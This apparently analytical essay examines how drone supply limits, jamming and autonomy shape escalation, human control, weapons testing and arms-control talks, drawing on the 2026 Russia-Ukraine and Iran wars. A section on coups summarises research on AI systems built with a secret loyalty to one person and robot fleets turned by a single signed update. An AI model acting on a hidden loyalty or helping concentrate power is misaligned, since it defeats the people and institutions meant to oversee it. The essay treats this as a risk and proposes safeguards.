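A stock of 900 munitions lasts 45 days if 25 are fired and five are delivered each day. An enemy that knows these numbers has a good reason to wait until they run out.

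The country that is running out may therefore want to attack while it still can. Political scientists often explain this with a bargaining model associated with James Fearon. Let p₁ be the country's chance of winning if it fights now, p₂ its chance if it waits, and c the cost of war as a share of what is at stake. If it expects a later settlement to reflect its weaker position, it does better to fight now when

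p₁ − p₂ > c

Suppose a country's chance of winning a war will fall from 60 percent now to 40 percent later. If its losses from fighting would equal a tenth of the value of the stake, fighting now is worth 50 percent of the stake on average and waiting is worth 40 percent. If the losses would equal a quarter, fighting now is worth only 35 percent and the country should settle. Machines that spare soldiers' lives reduce these losses, which makes an early attack more attractive. Good repair and steady production make an early attack less attractive because they keep the country's later chance of winning close to its current one.

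Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 is the classic example of a supply limit leading to escalation. After the United States cut off its oil, Japanese planners expected their reserves to last two years at most. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December and seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies soon afterwards. There is no comparably clear case of a country starting a war because its drones were running out. A shortage of small drones is unlikely to cause one, since a country can build more of them far sooner than it can find new oil.

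Evidence that shortages lead to peace is just as thin. The ceasefire between the United States and Iran came after about 40 days of fighting. By then the United States had used up to half its stock of some missile types, according to a CSIS survey cited by Welsch. That could have been a reason to stop, but the closure of the Strait of Hormuz was also driving up energy prices, and none of the available accounts shows which mattered more.

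Russia's behaviour suggests a third response to limited stocks, which is to spread attacks out. Welsch finds little sign that Russia saves up drones, and thinks the number it launches depends mainly on how many it can build. But Russia does save missiles, and fires them in much larger waves in winter. A quiet month may therefore mean that Russia is preparing a bigger attack, and an opponent that mistakes the quiet for restraint could be badly unprepared.

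### How the Iran war weakened Ukraine's defences

Ukraine intercepted 17 percent of Russia's ballistic missiles in April 2026, down from an average of 37 percent in the first quarter. Welsch thinks the likely reason is a shortage of interceptors, including the PAC-3 missiles used by American-made Patriot batteries, after the United States and its allies fired so many in the war with Iran.

Russia launched 48 ballistic missiles that month, so Ukraine stopped about eight. At the earlier rate it would have stopped about 18. If each missile had the same independent chance of interception, a drop this large would happen by luck less than once in a hundred months. But missiles arrive in groups and Patriots protect only some cities, so luck is more plausible than this calculation implies. Russia may also have chosen less protected targets.

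The other interception rates support Welsch's explanation. Ukraine still stopped 89 percent of drones and 89 percent of cruise missiles, which it can shoot down with fighter jets, interceptor drones and other weapons. A general collapse of its air defences would have lowered these rates too. The first-quarter average includes March, when the Iran war was under way, so the figures are not a clean comparison of the periods before and after the war began.

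A shortage like this can spread a war's effects to countries outside it. CSIS analysts cited by Welsch warn that depleted stocks weaken deterrence against China in the Indo-Pacific and against Russia in Europe. Russia fired about as many ballistic missiles in April as in March, so it did not obviously rush to exploit the shortage. The greater danger was the following winter, when Russia could fire its saved missiles at a country with fewer interceptors.

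Cheap interceptor drones help with only part of this problem. Using them against attacking drones can save expensive missiles for harder targets, but they are much too slow to catch a ballistic missile. A country with plenty of them can therefore still be almost defenceless against other weapons.

### Factories, power plants and railways

The military analyst Gustav Gressel, cited by Welsch, concluded that Ukraine had to disrupt Russian missile and drone production before winter. Ukraine would not need interceptors for drones destroyed in the factory. Russia launched about 220 long-range drones a day in April. A two-week shutdown of the plants that made half of them would leave Russia with about 1,500 fewer to launch, of which roughly 170 would have got through.

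Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's production. In April 2024 Ukraine sent a light aircraft converted into a drone more than 1,000 km to Yelabuga, where Russia builds its version of the Shahed. It hit a dormitory and injured about a dozen people. In spring 2025 Ukraine stopped production at Russia's only optical fibre factory. That July, Ukrainian drones struck a plant in Izhevsk that makes air-defence systems and attack drones, killing three people. In August 2025 a Russian attack damaged a plant near Kyiv owned by Baykar, the Turkish maker of the TB2 drone.

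Electricity and transport are targets for some of the same reasons, since a drone factory cannot run without power or parts. Russia also attacks them to wear down civilians. Russian strikes damaged 9 gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity in the winter of 2025–2026, and Ukraine had restored about 4 gigawatts by spring. Attacks on locomotives and freight cars rose from about 42 a month in late 2025 to 75 in early 2026, according to figures Welsch cites.

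Attacks on the radio links used to control drones can also widen a war. Welsch reports that Ukraine's air force destroyed newly built relay stations in Belarus in February 2026 because Russia used them to control drones. That brought the fighting into another country, although in the spring Welsch still described an offensive from Belarus only as a threat. Turkey, a NATO member, did not respond with force to the damage at Baykar's plant. These attacks escalated the war by extending its reach, but they did not bring a new army into it.

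Destroying factories may also achieve less than the attacker hopes. According to Janes, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that American and Israeli strikes had degraded Iran's defence industry by 90 percent and that Iran would need years to rebuild. Iran was launching attack drones again by June and claimed in November to be using a new air-defence system. It may have had these weapons in storage, or production may have recovered faster than Cooper expected. Cooper also had an interest in describing the campaign as a success.

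Producers can adapt by spreading production across hundreds of small workshops, which are harder to destroy in a sudden attack than one large plant. But these workshops are often in towns, next to people's homes, so a long bombing campaign to stop production has to hit more places and will probably kill more civilians.

### A supplier to both sides

China is the most important source of drone parts for both Ukraine and Russia, so neither can bomb its enemy's main supplier. Tollast puts China's share of the world market for multirotor drones and their components at about 80 percent. China can therefore influence the war without sending troops.

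Export controls are only part of that influence, because Chinese companies also write the software. In March 2022, users of drones made by DJI, the Chinese company behind the Mavic, complained that an unannounced update had stopped them from refusing later ones. A DJI device called AeroScope could also show where a drone's pilot was standing, which Russian forces could exploit. Ukrainian programmers eventually found a way around it. A government could use the same tools to influence a war, though Tollast does not show that Beijing ordered any of this.

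China could in principle reduce the violence by cutting off the supply of parts to both armies, but it has favoured Russia. Cutting off only one side makes that side run out sooner, which tempts it to attack early or settle on bad terms. Ukraine has so far found substitutes and middlemen, and each new restriction gives it and its allies more reason to build their own parts. China may therefore prefer to threaten a complete ban rather than impose one.

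A crisis over Taiwan would be more dangerous because China would be both the supplier and the opponent. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has proposed filling the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed systems to slow an invasion. If those systems needed Chinese magnets or batteries, China could stop exports weeks before attacking. American and Taiwanese leaders would then have to decide whether the ban was a trade dispute or the start of a war, while their stocks of parts ran down.

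Simmons-Edler and colleagues draw on political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider's "capability/vulnerability paradox". A technology that makes a country powerful can also leave it exposed if the technology depends on a resource that others control. They apply the idea to chips, data and AI experts, and suggest that countries could compete for these as they have for oil. Reserves of parts are a fairly cheap way to reduce the danger, since a country with a year's supply does not have to treat an export ban as an emergency.

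### Longer wars

Some wars end because one side runs out of soldiers, and machines can delay that. Suppose an army has 100,000 front-line troops, loses 6,000 a month and recruits 5,000. It will lose a fifth of its strength in 20 months. If machines cut its losses by 10 percent, the same decline takes 50 months. If they cut losses by a sixth, the army stops shrinking and can fight as long as it has money and machines.

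Cheap drones have made it easier for Russia and Ukraine to keep fighting, but they also add to each army's losses of soldiers, which might eventually force one country to stop. Dmytro Korniienko, an analyst cited by Welsch, said in the spring that Russia was losing more soldiers than it could recruit on contract, and that the Kremlin did not want to order a mobilisation.

Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, expects the outcome to depend on which side runs out of strength first and on what China and the United States do. Foreign suppliers can delay that exhaustion for years. In Bellany's model, described earlier, two sides that replace their losses quickly enough can stay in a stalemate indefinitely.

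A longer war leaves more time for escalation. If the chance that a war spreads to another country is 1 percent a month, it is 11 percent over one year and 38 percent over four. Reliable supplies might lower the monthly chance, because a government that can replace its losses has less reason to gamble. But if they halved it to 0.5 percent and made a one-year war last three years, the total chance would still rise, from 11 to about 17 percent.

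## What do these limits mean for human control of weapons?

A person controls a weapon in a useful sense if they decide what it attacks, know roughly how it will behave and can stop it in time. Jamming and a shortage of pilots give armies a reason to accept less of this control, because a weapon that needs neither a radio link nor a pilot can work without them. But autonomous weapons still need people to charge, arm, repair and supply them. Any of those people may notice what a weapon is doing, and can delay it or refuse to help.

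### Why armies want weapons that work without a link

Suppose a pilot hits the target with 60 percent of the drones that keep their link, while software acting alone hits it with 40 percent of its drones. If j is the chance of losing the link, a drone that needs its pilot to the end hits the target in (1 − j) × 60 percent of sorties. The software therefore hits more often once j exceeds one-third, even though the pilot is more accurate when the link holds.

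An army does best with drones that have both a human operator and software that can finish the attack if the link to the operator is lost. If half of all drones lose their link, letting the software finish the attack raises the success rate from 30 to 50 percent. But nobody can call off the half that have lost their link, and that share rises whenever the enemy adds jammers.

How much this matters depends on what the software does after the link drops. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats "last mile targeting" separately from swarms and from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. Software that follows a truck the pilot has already chosen mostly carries out a human decision, while software that looks for its own truck makes that decision itself. The same camera and computer can do both, and combining them is tempting because a drone that loses its chosen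 truck behind a barn could then look for another instead of crashing.

Letting software choose targets is much more dangerous in some places than in others. Suppose it recognises 90 percent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. If half of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are military, it targets 450 of them and five civilian vehicles. On a road far behind the front, where only ten in 1,000 are military, the same software targets nine military vehicles and about ten civilian ones, so more than half of its targets are wrong. The nearly empty contested zone is safer for such a weapon than a city, but it still contains wounded and surrendering soldiers.

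The military case for more autonomy is strong. CSIS's figures for automatic guidance, given earlier, imply that ten hits might take about 13 launches instead of 67, and crews run a risk on every launch. Fewer misses also leave fewer live warheads in fields and villages. A commander who refuses such a system may lose soldiers it would have saved.

However, much of this benefit does not require software to choose targets. A supply robot that can drive itself home after losing the link to its operator saves people from having to fetch it, and it does not decide whom to kill. Software that guides a drone only in the last seconds of its flight also leaves the choice of target with the pilot.

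Fibre-optic cable offers another way to keep a person in control despite jamming, but this year's price rise makes it less attractive. At $30 a kilometre, 20 km of fibre costs $600, so even an army that would rather keep its pilots may choose a cheaper targeting module. Governments that want human control therefore have a reason to secure a supply of fibre.

The United States plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, the top level of command for operations. Two months after the September announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A dedicated command could bring together people who know how to test autonomous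 weapons. It would also have a budget, and staff with an interest in using more of these weapons.

*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also wants to more quickly approve weapons that shoot down drones. Shooting down drones is one of the better uses for autonomy, because drones can arrive faster than people can aim at them and have nobody aboard. The main danger is to crewed aircraft nearby and to people on the ground who could be hit by falling debris.

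### Testing weapons that keep changing

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it conducts its own legal reviews. A lawyer can judge a rifle mostly by its bullet and the wounds it causes, but the legality of an autonomous weapon also depends on what its software attacks, and reviewers need tests to find that out.

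Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, sets American policy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The exceptions include human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks.

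The directive requires the military to test a weapon again if an update or machine learning alters how it operates. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those of the original. In Ukraine, countermeasures change within weeks, so a strict reading of this rule could require almost continuous reviews. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

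The definitions determine which weapons get this extra scrutiny. A drone that follows a target its pilot selected counts as semi-autonomous and usually doesn't need senior review. An update that lets it select its own target makes it autonomous, with no change an inspector could see from outside. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, warns that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning even as the Pentagon adds AI to more weapons, and recommends updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

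If a weapon attacks the wrong target with probability p in each test trial, the chance of seeing no mistakes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that p is below a given level, testers need enough error-free trials to bring this chance, calculated at that level, down to 5 percent.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed | Time at 10 a day | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
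| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 1 month | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 10 months | 1 month |

At ten trials a day, even the easier test takes about as long as the makers of long-range drones need for a major modification, so a new version might arrive just as the test ends.

A large army can avoid this by running more trials at once. Using up 3,000 FPVs at $500 each would cost $1.5 million and take less than 2 percent of the drones Ukraine uses in a month. A shortage of time or money is therefore a poor excuse for not testing a new targeting program on a drone that a country makes by the hundred thousand. But a brigade workshop that modifies ten robots cannot run 3,000 trials on them.

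Even a perfect test result covers only the conditions tested. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 studies and concluded that nobody can fully assure the reliability of autonomous weapons, because their subsystems interact unpredictably and combat brings situations that designers did not expect. It also found no practical method for getting software to judge proportionality, which means weighing expected harm to civilians against military advantage. The studies date from 2013 to 2023, so the doubts they raise about object recognition are partly out of date. Better recognition does not solve the proportionality problem, since a weapon can identify a tank correctly without detecting that a family is sheltering beside it.

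Ukraine's defence ministry approves each model for service through a process called codification, which the government simplified during the war. But units modify almost every ground robot they receive, so the robots used in combat often differ from the approved models. Accounts of the workshops mention test runs after these changes, but not a new legal review.

A new radio or battery rarely affects what a weapon attacks, but some hardware changes do. If mechanics replace a camera with a cheaper one, software trained on sharper images may mistake a minibus for an armoured car.

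A workable rule would let workshops change radios, wheels and batteries freely, but lock the targeting software so that it runs only with approved cameras and signed updates. Lawyers could approve a weapon for particular targets, places and lengths of time, and each new software version would need to pass the same tests before installation. The lock would annoy some soldiers, who might bypass it, as soldiers have with DJI's software.

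AI may speed up both software updates and the testing of them. The Pentagon's new procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If weapons programmers use such tools, updates will arrive faster. The same tools could write tests and run thousands of simulated attacks overnight, although simulations miss the problems their designers overlook.

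### Would mechanics refuse to help a dictator?

Rulers need soldiers who will obey. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Refusal does not always work. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing, but China's leaders replaced him and the army went in.

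Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this restraint. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty. A small group could gain sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. A coup with armed robots would combine two risks that Grey and Segerie categorize separately in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), autonomous weapons and concentrated power. They expect most real cases to combine several categories.

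Software updates make the problem worse because a single update, signed by the few people able to do so, might turn 50,000 robots against their own country's parliament. A general trying to do the same with 50,000 soldiers would need a great many of them to cooperate.

The people who keep the robots running could still refuse, but their refusal would take effect at very different speeds.

| Who refuses | What they are likely to know | When the force feels it |
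|---|---|---|
| Pilots | The target | At once |
| People who charge and arm robots | The place and the weapon | Within hours |
| Mechanics | The damage to each robot | Days to months |
| Factory workers | The size of the order | Weeks to months |

Autonomy first removes the job of the pilot, who knows the most about the target. Automating the steering would cut only about a tenth of the posts in a Rubicon detachment, but the remaining staff would be in a worse position to object because they know less about the target. A technician who replaces a motor, for example, may never learn where the robot went next.

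The mechanics' refusal matters more the faster the robots break down. Suppose a ruler starts with 1,000 working robots and every mechanic walks out. In heavy fighting, where a tenth of the robots might break down or be lost each day, about 480 would be left after a week and 40 after a month. In a quiet capital, where the rate might be only 1 percent a day, about 930 would be left after a week and 740 after a month. A mechanics' strike could therefore cripple an invasion but barely affect a coup.

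South Korea shows how short such a crisis can be. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed the fences and voted the decree down within three hours, and Yoon lifted it about three hours later. The Constitutional Court later credited this outcome to the resistance of citizens and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police. Armed robots at the gates would have needed charged batteries that night, but not repairs, spare parts or replacements.

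A coup can succeed with a tiny part of an army. In South Korea in 1961, Park Chung-hee seized power with about 3,500 soldiers out of some 600,000. If one technician can charge and arm 20 robots, a ruler with 1,000 robots needs only 50 technicians. The ruler can choose them for their loyalty, pay them well and keep them apart from the rest of the army.

Support staff may do more good before a coup than during it, because one of them might reveal the plan. A full Rubicon detachment has 474 people. If each person who knows about the plan has a 1 percent chance of warning someone, the chance of at least one warning is 99 percent with 474 people but only 40 percent with 50. However, a ruler would tell most of them they were preparing for an exercise, so fewer would know about the plan.

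Robots can watch a street or shoot at a crowd, but they cannot yet search a ministry or arrest a cabinet, so a ruler attempting a coup would still need police or soldiers. The need for their cooperation protects against a coup, but this protection will weaken as robots learn to handle doors, stairs and people. If robots could also recharge and reload one another, the technicians who do that work would lose most of their leverage. A ruler facing mostly unarmed people would need far less from the machines than an army facing Russia's drones does, so the need for human cooperation could stop protecting a country's own people several years before machines can fight a long war.

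Machines could also make some coups harder. Officers who want to overthrow an elected government need troops too, and a robot that reliably refused illegal orders would not help them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend building military AI to obey the law instead of an individual. One safeguard for robots would be to require two independent institutions to sign any update that affects weapons or the chain of command. This might delay an urgent update by a few hours, which seems acceptable. The requirement would not protect against a ruler who controlled both institutions.

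### Can anyone verify what is inside a drone?

Satellites can detect airfields, large drones and big factories. Inspectors can count missiles or uncrewed ships much as they have counted bombers. Small drones are far harder to count, because hundreds of scattered workshops assemble them from parts that hobbyists and farmers also buy.

A secret force of 100,000 quadcopters would need two to six tonnes of magnets, based on CSIS's figures for each motor. An electric car's motor typically contains one or two kilograms, so this is about as much as a few thousand cars use, and no customs service could spot such a small amount in world trade.

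A supplier can still slow an army down by refusing to sell parts. But a shortage of motors or batteries affects piloted and autonomous drones alike, and a shortage of optical fibre mostly affects drones that a person controls. Restrictions on small AI computers would target autonomous drones more directly. The Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, for example, carried an Nvidia minicomputer. But factories and universities buy similar computers for ordinary robots, and each drone needs only one.

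Software is the hardest part to check. If 1 percent of an army's drones carry a forbidden program, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that does. But the army could remove the program before the inspection and restore it within hours. Investigators can sometimes recover the code from the wreckage after an attack, as Ukrainian specialists did in Zaporizhzhia, but the explosion or encryption can prevent this.

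Rules are difficult to sustain when nobody can verify compliance. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) describes AI governance as a dilemma in which each country gains by racing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. Countries can sustain restraint if they are patient and can detect and punish cheating well enough. If a government gains one unit for each month it cheats and loses 12 units when caught, it benefits from cheating whenever it expects to stay hidden for more than a year. It could hide a targeting program for that long, but might not be able to hide a large new factory.

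Dasdan judges AI less suitable for agreements than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on most of eight dimensions, and uses the drone war in Ukraine to illustrate the competitive pressure. The judgement is qualitative and covers AI as a whole. Autonomous weapons may be somewhat easier to regulate because they eventually attack in public and leave wreckage.

Recording attacks may therefore be a better way to control these weapons than regulating parts. Ukrainian units already submit video of their strikes to earn points. The army could also require a sealed log that shows who chose the target, when the link dropped and what the software did afterwards. Units would have a reason to comply if strikes without a log earned no points. The logs would help a government control its own forces, but few governments at war would show them to an enemy or a foreign inspector. The most autonomous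 strikes would often have the worst records, because a drone that has lost its link can't send its log and the explosion might destroy the only copy.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, which 128 countries have ratified. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of these countries can block a decision.

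In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, a first step toward talks on a possible treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the expert group's report from that month heavily watered down. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account rely on what delegates said about closed meetings.

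The next step was a conference in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Most countries at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. According to Løvold, the text at about 2 a.m. on the last night still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

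ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could focus on what was not achieved. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Campaigners blamed the outcome on Russia and the United States, either of which can still block a binding text in 2028.

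If makers of long-range drones need four to six weeks for each major modification, they could make 17 to 26 modifications in the two years before the talks are due to finish. Rules about particular designs would be out of date before anyone signed them. Limits on what a weapon may attack, where and for how long would last longer, and they would keep such weapons out of the places where false alarms are most common.

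The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has recommended limits of this kind since 2021. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot predict. In August, an ICRC working paper (2026) set out elements for a legally binding agreement.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may have to look outside the CCW to get one. In the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons this autumn, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A group of willing countries could also write its own treaty, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia, China and the United States never joined the mine ban, although it led many other countries to destroy their stocks. Estonia, Latvia,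 Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left it since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because they thought they might need mines to defend their borders.
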